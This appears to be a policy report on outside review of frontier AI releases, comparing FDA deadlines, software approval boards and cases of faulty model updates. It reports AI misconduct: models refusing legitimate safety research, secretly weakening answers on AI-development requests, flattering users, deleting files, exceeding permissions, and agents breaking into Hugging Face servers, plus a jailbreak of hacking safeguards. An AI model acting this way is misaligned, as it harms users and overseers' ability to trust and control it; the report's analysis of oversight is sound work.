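In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation. The report came two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

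Security is a reasonable argument for limiting how many organisations hold an unreleased model with strong hacking skills, but testing in sequence leaves later testers less time. If American officials take all 30 days and the developer keeps its launch date, British testers can start no earlier than the trusted partners, and may find a fault too late for the developer to fix it before the public release. If both governments tested during the same 30 days, they could divide the work.

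This sequence is also odd because CAISSI, with $10 million a year, is much smaller than AISI and could quickly fall behind. If it could run two full reviews at once, each lasting 20 working days, it would complete roughly 25 a year, while The Future Society's sample contained about 65 potentially risky updates a year from only five developers. The classified threshold presumably excludes many of those updates, but the public can't know how many.

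CAISSI has also had trouble keeping leaders. According to the Associated Press (AP), its director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute was acting director in November. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this will let politics influence the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money.

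In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports. Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed account of a model's hacking capabilities could help attackers. But the centre could still publish how many days it had for testing, which version it tested and whether the developer fixed the problems it found. Without this information, nobody outside government can check whether a 30-day window is long enough.

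### Whether any review changed a release

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of outsiders changing a launch. Officials asked OpenAI to limit the release, and it did so, publicly citing their request. But nobody has published a test result that explains the request, so the public cannot tell whether the review found a fault or officials wanted more time. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI changed the model because of what officials found.

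AISI's work on GPT-5.5 is better evidence that testing itself can change a product. The institute found a way past the safeguards around the model, and OpenAI updated them, but AISI couldn't confirm that the last update worked.

Another finding by AISI improved a later model. The institute told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused some of its requests for help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem, and the refusal rate on its test fell from around 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6. This was a benefit of outside review, although the fault had made the models less useful to researchers rather than dangerous to the public.

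Other findings reach the public too late to affect the first release. On September 28, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. By then OpenAI had been rolling Astra out for more than three weeks.

None of these cases shows an outside reviewer's test result stopping a release. Such a case may exist but be confidential, since reviewers sign non-disclosure agreements and the American framework is secret.

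In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. The link between a test result and the release decision is much more direct here than in any of the outside reviews.

OpenAI's staff had access to the model without needing a notice period, and the people who received their results could cancel the launch. An outside team might have found the same fault with enough time and access, but it would then have had to persuade OpenAI to act. But internal testing works only if the company is willing to give up a launch when the results are bad, and outsiders can't check how often a company has seen similar results and released the model anyway.

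## What deadlines and approval steps have done in medicine and software

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI models that get longer outside reviews cause less harm. The closest measurements come from American drug regulation, where reviewers have worked to deadlines since 1992, and from surveys of software teams.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it charge companies fees in exchange for faster decisions. The FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months (later 10), or within six months for "priority" drugs, meaning those for conditions that existing drugs treat poorly or not at all. If it missed the target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health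 News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the near-deadline drugs, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the other drugs.

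The FDA could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also said the agency had approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group should have been small and unusual, but in the researchers' corrected data only 88 of 314 drugs counted as near-deadline. The two sides may have counted deadlines differently, since a resubmitted application gets a new deadline.

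Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, his corrected results showed serious safety problems in 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5% of the 226 others (about 11). The gap is probably too large to be chance, but it rests on few cases. If five of the 13 were errors, the 15% would fall to 9%.

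Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with more data and first checked whether the deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. Among priority drugs still awaiting approval, the approval rate in month six, when the deadline fell, was about eight times the rate in month four. By month eight it had dropped to a twelfth of its peak, and there was no such peak before 1992.

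They then followed 337 drugs and compared those approved in the two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, how many drugs already treated the disease and whether the drug had priority status. The table gives odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The ranges come from their published standard errors.

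| Later event | Odds ratio, near-deadline drugs against others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If 5% of the other drugs received a new black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean about 15% of the near-deadline drugs did. The figure for withdrawals is larger but much less certain, because withdrawals are rare. The near-deadline drugs also had significantly more safety alerts.

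### Rushed reviews or harder cases

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers cut short the last steps of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Everyone can see immediately when a review is late, but a bad label may take years to cause visible trouble. The direct evidence for this explanation is weak, however. Drugs approved near the deadline were less likely to have gone to an outside committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

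Another explanation is that reviewers approve the easy drugs early and argue about the difficult ones until time runs out. The difficult drugs would then have more problems later even if nobody had rushed. The main comparison can't rule this out, because it groups drugs approved long before the deadline with drugs approved after it. Carpenter and colleagues address the problem better with an additional check, which compares near-deadline drugs with drugs that reached approval at a similar stage before deadlines existed, and they report that it supports their result.

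Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reject the result altogether. They say the 2012 data contain clear errors and the analysis omits obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the gap). After cleaning the data and adding variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Neither side was neutral, since Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had written the agency's reply in 2008, and the researchers he criticized were defending their own earlier paper.

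A later study by Downing and colleagues gives the deadline effect some support from outside this dispute. According to HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*, near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. A BMJ summary reports that this group included 52 drugs and that the median follow-up was 11.7 years. This finding makes it less likely that bad data alone produced the original result.

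Downing and colleagues also found that drugs with review times under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others, so a fast review is not necessarily a bad one. This finding is consistent with both the idea that easy cases finish early and the idea that the harm comes from hurrying at the end.

*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This result is compatible with Carpenter's work, although people often cite it as evidence against that work. Deadlines could make some approvals worse while the extra staff that the fees paid for made others better. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, since patients got useful drugs sooner.

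A more serious objection to longer reviews is that many safety problems may be impossible to find before a drug goes on sale. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found that priority status and an existing boxed warning predicted these later events, but that other easily measured information from the review generally did not. They conclude that reviewers might not be able to avoid these events with the data they now receive. That conclusion goes a little far, because a reviewer can notice things in a file that are hard to quantify. But it is a good reason to ask what information reviewers get, as well as how long they have to review it.

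### Rushing without a formal deadline

Reviewers can also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. This estimate is rough, and it assumes that the rush caused the extra harm.

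According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, the official deadlines did not drive this pattern. An FDA spokesperson replied that almost 40% of approvals came in December during the 1980s and up to 1992, and that the agency had since spread them out more. The 1992 deadlines may therefore have reduced the December rush while creating another kind. A deadline that starts when each application arrives spreads the work over the year, while the end of December is the same date for every drug.

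Cohen and colleagues suggest that a regulator either spread its approvals more evenly or put some of the drugs it approves in busy periods into a "holding tank" and review them again before the final go-ahead. The second remedy delays only some drugs, but it works only if the regulator can still hold a product back.

### Three ways to change an approved product

These studies are about new drugs, whereas most AI updates change a product that people already use. The FDA has separate rules for changes to existing products, and three of those rules resemble proposals for AI.

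A drug company that wants to make a moderate manufacturing change, such as certain container changes, can send the FDA a "changes being effected in 30 days" supplement. The company must first test the effect of the change. It may start selling the altered product 30 days after the FDA receives the supplement, unless the FDA tells it within that time that information is missing or that the change needs prior approval. If the FDA later rejects the change, it can order the company to stop distributing the product.

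Makers of high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, can submit a 30-day notice to the FDA for changes to how they manufacture a device. If the FDA finds the notice inadequate, it tells the company within the 30 days, and the change moves to a review with a 135-day target.

The third route is a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into device law in December 2022. When a company applies to sell a device, it also describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules.

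| Route | What it covers | When the company can go ahead | What the FDA can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day drug supplement | Moderate manufacturing changes | After 30 days without an objection | Require prior approval, or stop distribution later |
| 30-day device notice | Manufacturing changes to high-risk devices | After 30 days without an objection | Move the change to a longer review |
| Change control plan | Changes described in advance, including software updates | When the change passes the agreed tests | Refuse the plan at the start |

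The two 30-day routes are poor precedents for giving 30 days' notice of a new AI model. They cover changes to how a company makes a product, while a new active ingredient needs a full application. Moving an AI model to different chips is comparable to a manufacturing change, but retraining it is closer to altering the drug. To share urgent safety information quickly, drug companies can strengthen a warning on a label as soon as the FDA receives the supplement, which is a precedent for exempting urgent security fixes from an AI notice period.

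A change control plan, in which a company agrees on limits with reviewers once, is a better model for routine AI updates. As an invented example, suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new machines, as long as each new version finds at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of test cases. The company could then update the software every month without asking again.

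Repeated testing can weaken such a plan. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that independently tries 20 bad versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test cases. A plan for a general-purpose chatbot is harder to write because nobody can list in advance all the tasks people will use it for, but it could still cover narrow matters, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

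There is little direct evidence on whether any of these routes prevents harm. Carpenter and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out thousands of other FDA reviews with deadlines, including those of devices. A fair test would also be difficult because a device may go through dozens of changes before a recall. Researchers would have to work out which change caused the fault and whether a longer review would have caught it. Change control plans are probably too new to have a long safety record.

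### Outside approval of software changes

Many software companies also require a change advisory board or a senior manager outside the team to approve a change before it goes live. DORA, a research programme that Google acquired in 2018, has studied whether this helps.

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* uses almost 1,000 survey responses from that year, mostly about how the respondents' own teams build and release software. Teams that needed formal approval from outside the team were slower and less stable, while teams whose members clearly understood the process for making changes were faster and more stable. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that the research found no evidence linking more formal outside review to a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure and need repair.

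DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches of changes less often. It reports that the data supported this hypothesis, in a passage quoted by Redgate, a company that sells database tools. If each of 30 changes independently has a 2% chance of containing a fault, a release combining them has a 45% chance of containing at least one. The expected number of faults is the same as in 30 separate releases, but engineers have to work out which change is responsible, and withdrawing the release also removes the changes that worked. The 30 changes also form 435 pairs, any of which might interact badly.

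An earlier analysis by the same programme gave a similar result. According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, Nicole Forsgren, Gene Kim and Jez Humble used surveys from 2014 to 2017 for their book *Accelerate*. They found that teams that needed outside approval delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures, with no difference in the change fail rate. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a passage from the book that calls outside approval worse than having no approval process.

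That conclusion is too strong for this kind of survey. The respondents were not a random sample, and they estimated their own failure rates. Someone who finds the approval board annoying may remember more of its delays than its useful objections. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software and opposes such boards, mentions that companies sometimes set them up after a series of failed releases. If companies with fragile software are more likely to have boards, the boards could prevent many failures and still show no advantage in a survey. To measure a board's effect, researchers would need to follow teams before and after they introduced or abolished one, preferably using failure records from the teams' systems.

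The change fail rate also counts all failures equally, whether a change breaks one button or crashes millions of Windows computers, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024. An approval board that let small errors through but stopped one disaster every ten years could be worth having, yet a survey of failure rates would hardly show its benefit.

A later report, DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023*, found that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher software delivery performance. This suggests that prompt review is compatible with fast delivery, but colleagues usually do code reviews, so the result doesn't test approval by outsiders. Many companies also have to separate duties, so that nobody can both write a change and approve it, but a colleague on the same team could often meet that requirement without an approval board.

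### What carries over to AI

The drug studies are a warning for AI reviewers about the last days before a decision, but missing a deadline has a different effect at the FDA. A drug stays off the market until the FDA decides, even if the agency is late, whereas an AI release under a notice rule normally goes ahead when the reviewer runs out of time. An FDA reviewer may therefore rush towards an approval, while an AI reviewer is more likely to leave tests undone. The drug data don't show how much harm those missing tests would cause, so it would be wrong to apply the odds ratio of 3.27 to AI releases.

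The FDA can also refuse approval, and a company must give it a standard file with the trial results, manufacturing details and proposed label before the review begins. Most AI notice schemes include neither the power to refuse nor a standard file. If METR had received such a file on the first day, it would not have had to wait five days for OpenAI's most important answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The standard file is probably the easiest part of drug regulation to copy, because developers already prepare much of the material for their system cards.

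A drug company also can't change the molecule halfway through the review, whereas AI developers often change their models during theirs. Even the FDA's six months for a priority drug is far longer than the days or weeks AI reviewers have had. But copying the FDA's timelines for AI notice periods would be a mistake, because a drug review largely examines trials the company has already finished, while AI reviewers often have to run the tests themselves.

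The software evidence applies best to routine updates of a hosted chatbot, which the developer can reverse within hours. If every such update needed outside approval, developers would probably bundle their changes. The DORA results are a much weaker objection to reviewing a model with new hacking skills, because such a model could work perfectly for every paying customer and never count as a failed change.

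Bunching is likely to be a problem for AI too. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models at about the same time in September 2026, and a small government office with 30 days for each would have had to test both at the same time. The "holding tank" could help. If reviewers had tested a model during a busy period, the developer could keep it in limited release and open it to everyone after reviewers had checked it again. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 worked somewhat like this.

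Researchers could eventually repeat Carpenter's study with AI models, but they would need to know when reviewers and users each received the final version and which serious faults appeared later. Developers publish release dates but rarely say when reviewers got the final version. Even with complete records, researchers would need about 140 releases with rushed reviews and 140 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 15% against 5% in the share with serious faults. That total is roughly twice the number of updates in the Future Society's sample.

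## Faulty and unauthorised model updates as test cases

Until someone collects such records, the best evidence on AI comes from updates that went wrong and that developers later explained in public. Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves, and independent reporting sometimes contradicts them.

The useful questions about each case are whether outsiders with 30 days' notice and access to the complete product would probably have found the fault, and whether an insider control, such as requiring a second person to approve every change, would have prevented it.

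### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a fault known as sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and the model learns to give answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

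The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' response. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was obvious. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for about five days.

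OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Four employees said that users of the new version were more likely to come back each day. If this account is right, OpenAI's staff had found the fault and the company overruled them.

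Outside testers would probably have found the sycophancy too, since ordinary users noticed it almost immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models have a section on avoiding sycophancy, so testers would have had a reason to check. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. But a report from outsiders would have reached the same managers who had discounted a warning from their colleagues. It might have had more influence if the testers had been free to publish it.

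OpenAI might also not have given notice of this update. It expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it didn't proactively announce the update. Its chief executive did post about it on the day. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, to treat faults in behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to let volunteers try some updates early.

The March version that OpenAI restored was a poor baseline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. A reviewer who compared the April update only with its predecessor would have underestimated how far the model had drifted. This supports Ferrario and Hatherley's proposal to compare each update with the original deployment.

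A control against unauthorised changes by insiders would not have helped, because the people entitled to approve the update approved it, and users received the version OpenAI meant to release.

### Grok's unauthorised prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The new prompt told it to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI, which makes Grok, called the change unauthorised and had reversed it by the following evening, less than two days after it was made, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

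xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but admitted that someone had circumvented it. The company did not disclose who, as Neowin notes.

A notice period would not have helped in the xAI case, because a person who avoids internal review will not send outsiders a notice. Testers could have spent a month on the approved version and found nothing wrong with it. An insider control that blocked any prompt without a second person's approval probably would have worked, but xAI's rule evidently lacked that kind of enforcement.

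xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also promised a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, and IT-Online quotes xAI inviting the public to give feedback on every prompt change. Publishing the prompts makes an embarrassing edit easier to spot, but readers must trust that Grok receives the same text.

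xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. A second incident three months later suggests that the company had not done enough after the first. The word "unauthorised" also rests on xAI's own investigation. If a senior manager had ordered the May change, a second employee might simply have approved it.

### Old instructions in Grok's code

Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company updated code that feeds into the bot on X at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update accidentally brought back old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts, and the bot began to echo extremist views in them. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off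 the bot. The company then removed the old code and rebuilt the system.

xAI does not appear to have published who approved the update or what tests it passed. Members of Congress asked about both deployments in the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They wanted to know which checks xAI had introduced after May, whether it had followed its usual process in July, and whether tests had shown any warning signs.

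xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, also gave conflicting accounts of the cause. xAI said in its apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. According to Maginative, Musk wrote the same day that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model. Both accounts could be partly true, since old instructions may have brought out a tendency the model already had.

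Outside testers might well have found the fault, because users provoked it within hours. But the testers would have needed the full bot, running the updated code and connected to real posts on X, because a test of the model alone could have missed it. The notice rule would also have had to cover a code change that altered neither the weights nor, apparently, the prompt that xAI meant to use. For a change this small, a staged rollout to a few users seems more practical than a 30-day wait.

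An insider control could have helped if it compared everything the bot received with the text reviewers had approved. Checking only the weights would not have revealed the change.

### Claude's infrastructure faults

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse although Anthropic had not meant to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs.

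| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed or reversed on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long texts | September 4 to 16 |
| Wrong server setting | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code | September 2 |
| Fault in how the software chose words | August 25 or 26 | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out | September 4 (Haiku 3.5) and September 12 (Opus 3) |

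The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. After one request went to the wrong server, the same person's follow-up questions were likely to go there too, so a few customers had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

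The word-selection fault resulted from an attempted repair. Engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the problem it addressed, but the workaround had also been masking a deeper bug.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the product, and releases changes to a small group first. These checks did not catch the bugs in time. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which made its test scores look better than users' experience. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

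InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) draws on Anthropic's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the causes. But users' complaints support the timing, since they began in early August, weeks before the company opened an investigation.

Notice before a model release would not have prevented these faults, because they arose while Anthropic was running models it had already released. Even if outsiders had sent 300 separate test requests to Sonnet 4 in mid-August, only two or three would have gone to the wrong servers, and a slightly worse answer is hard to recognise. Requiring 30 days' notice for every traffic change would make the service very difficult to run. Continuous tests of the live product, which Anthropic promised afterwards, are a much better remedy.

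A second approver might have spotted one of the bugs, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone acted without permission.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic received another run of complaints in spring 2026, this time about deliberate changes to Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights and the API were unaffected. Anthropic gives the details in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

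On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses sometimes made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much faster answers. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic restored the old setting after 34 days. Goldman (2026) writes in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company made changes to Claude Code quietly, but Anthropic says it explained this one in a message inside the product. A trial with customers would probably have revealed their preference before the change became the default.

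To save computing time, Anthropic made a change on March 26 that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had taken earlier actions. The code had passed several human and automated reviews, and staff had used the product themselves. Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days. Outsiders could easily have missed it in a 30-day review window unless they left sessions idle and then continued them, but a few hundred programmers doing their normal work would have had a better chance of finding it.

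On April 16, Anthropic added a prompt instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. When the company later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. The choice of tests mattered more in this case than the time available. Outside testers with the broader set could probably have found the drop within days.

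Anthropic has promised broad tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt. It also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release, for changes that might make the model less capable. A soak period works much like a short notice period, except that Anthropic need not tell outsiders about it.

These faults made a programming tool less useful, and there is no sign that they made it dangerous. They are still relevant because the same gaps in testing could hide a change in safety behaviour.

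### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its 319-page system card disclosed that the model would secretly give weaker answers to requests about developing leading AI models. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable did tell users when it blocked their requests about hacking or biology.

Goldman reports that researchers began objecting within hours. The next day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible.

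This was an approved policy, so an insider control would not have stopped it. Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed it either. A tester sending 300 typical requests would have had only about a 9% chance of triggering the limit at least once, and would have seen no sign of it. Early access to a draft of the system card would have been much more useful than extra weeks with the model. Even then, reviewers concerned with dangerous capabilities might have welcomed the limit as a safeguard without objecting to the secrecy.

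The more serious dispute was about Fable's protection against hacking requests. InfoQ (2026) reports that before launch, more than 1,000 hours of work in an external bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, had produced no universal jailbreak, although AISI had made progress towards one. Amazon researchers then got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The June 12 export controls came after the American government learned of their report.

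Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. In the company's tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check at least part of the claim. Anthropic restored Fable with a new filter that blocks the bypass in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

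A longer window before release might have caught the bypass, especially if Amazon's team had taken part. The team's report reached the government within three days of the public release, though the researchers may have had access earlier. But the existing tests had missed the bypass, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company now promises the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Officials could then test the filters, where this fault lay.

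GPT-5.6 Sol also had extra testing during the limited release that officials had requested, but in July 2026 several users wrote that it had deleted their files or databases without permission. One of them, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, lost almost all the files on his Mac. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* cautions that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. The reports are too weak to count against the review, but outsiders should test agents for file deletion before release.

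### Harm before any release

From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and limited private data. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20 and disclosed its role the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

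A notice period tied to release could not have prevented this harm, because there was no release date to count back from. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. Outside monitoring during the tests could therefore have been more valuable than a review before them.

### The answers compared

In the table, "found" means only that testers would have noticed the fault. The developer could still have gone ahead.

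| Case | How long users had it | Would outside testing during a notice period have found it? | Would an insider control have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About five days | Probably, but OpenAI had already overruled internal doubts | No |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Less than two days | No, the change bypassed review | Probably, if the system enforced approval |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours | Possibly, with the full bot and live posts | Possibly, if it checked all the text the bot received |
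| Claude's infrastructure, 2025 | Up to six weeks | No | Probably not |
| Claude Code's reasoning setting, 2026 | 34 days | Probably, in a customer trial | No |
| Claude Code's memory bug, 2026 | 15 days | Possibly, with long everyday use | Probably not |
| Claude Code's length limit, 2026 | Four days | Probably, with broader tests | No |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, 2026 | One day before Anthropic promised to change them | Only if testers had the system card | No |
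| Fable 5's bypass, 2026 | Three days before suspension | Possibly, though earlier testing missed it | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Never released | No, the harm came first | Not a check on release files |

These answers are judgements, and hindsight makes some of them too generous. We now know to test GPT-4o for sycophancy, but before launch reviewers would have had to choose it from hundreds of possible behaviours. The "no" answers for Grok's May prompt and Hugging Face are firmer, because they follow from the order of events.

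The table can't give a success rate for either measure, since companies seldom disclose the releases they prevent. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports a rare exception, OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. If a review process stopped nine bad updates out of ten, the public might see only the tenth and conclude that the process had failed. Similarly, an approval system for insider changes could reject an unauthorised edit every month, and none of those edits would appear in the table.

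Popular products are also overrepresented. Millions of people used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and many complained publicly when something changed. A similar fault in a model that only a few hospitals or banks use might never become a public case.

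## Whether checksum checks and other insider controls prevent harmful releases

Security guides describe the steps in "staged checksum validation", which is not an established term, under names such as integrity verification and model signing. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends in the appendix to *Securing the AI Lifecycle* that developers regularly verify model weights with hashes, checksums and digital signatures.

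No published study appears to measure whether checksum checks reduce harmful AI releases. The checks take little effort to run and detect altered files very reliably. But no one replaced approved weights in any of the ten cases in the previous section, so even a perfect check of the weights would have prevented none of them.

### How the check works

The developer first freezes the files it wants reviewers to approve. A program then computes a hash of each file, often with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Simpler checksums catch accidental damage, but an attacker can craft a different file with the same checksum. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

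Next, the developer lists the hashes and signs the list. Without a signature, someone who replaced a file could also replace its hash in the list. A digital signature depends on a private key that only the signer should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the list hasn't changed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a format for signing models this way. One signature covers the whole list and goes in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

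The third step is to compare the files with the signed list at each hand-over. Google, which helped to develop OpenSSF's signing software, points out that one team may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product. It recommends a check whenever someone uploads the model to a shared store, chooses it for a product or uses it as the starting point for more training. *Sentry* (2025) also argues for verification at every step, because attackers can strike at different stages.

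The last step is to stop the release if anything differs. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes two settings for KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models. In "enforce" mode, the model doesn't start if a file differs or if the check can't be completed, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. In "warn" mode, the model starts anyway and the system reports the problem. Kliukovkin accepts this mode only as a temporary step for companies introducing the checks, since it doesn't protect anyone from a bad file.

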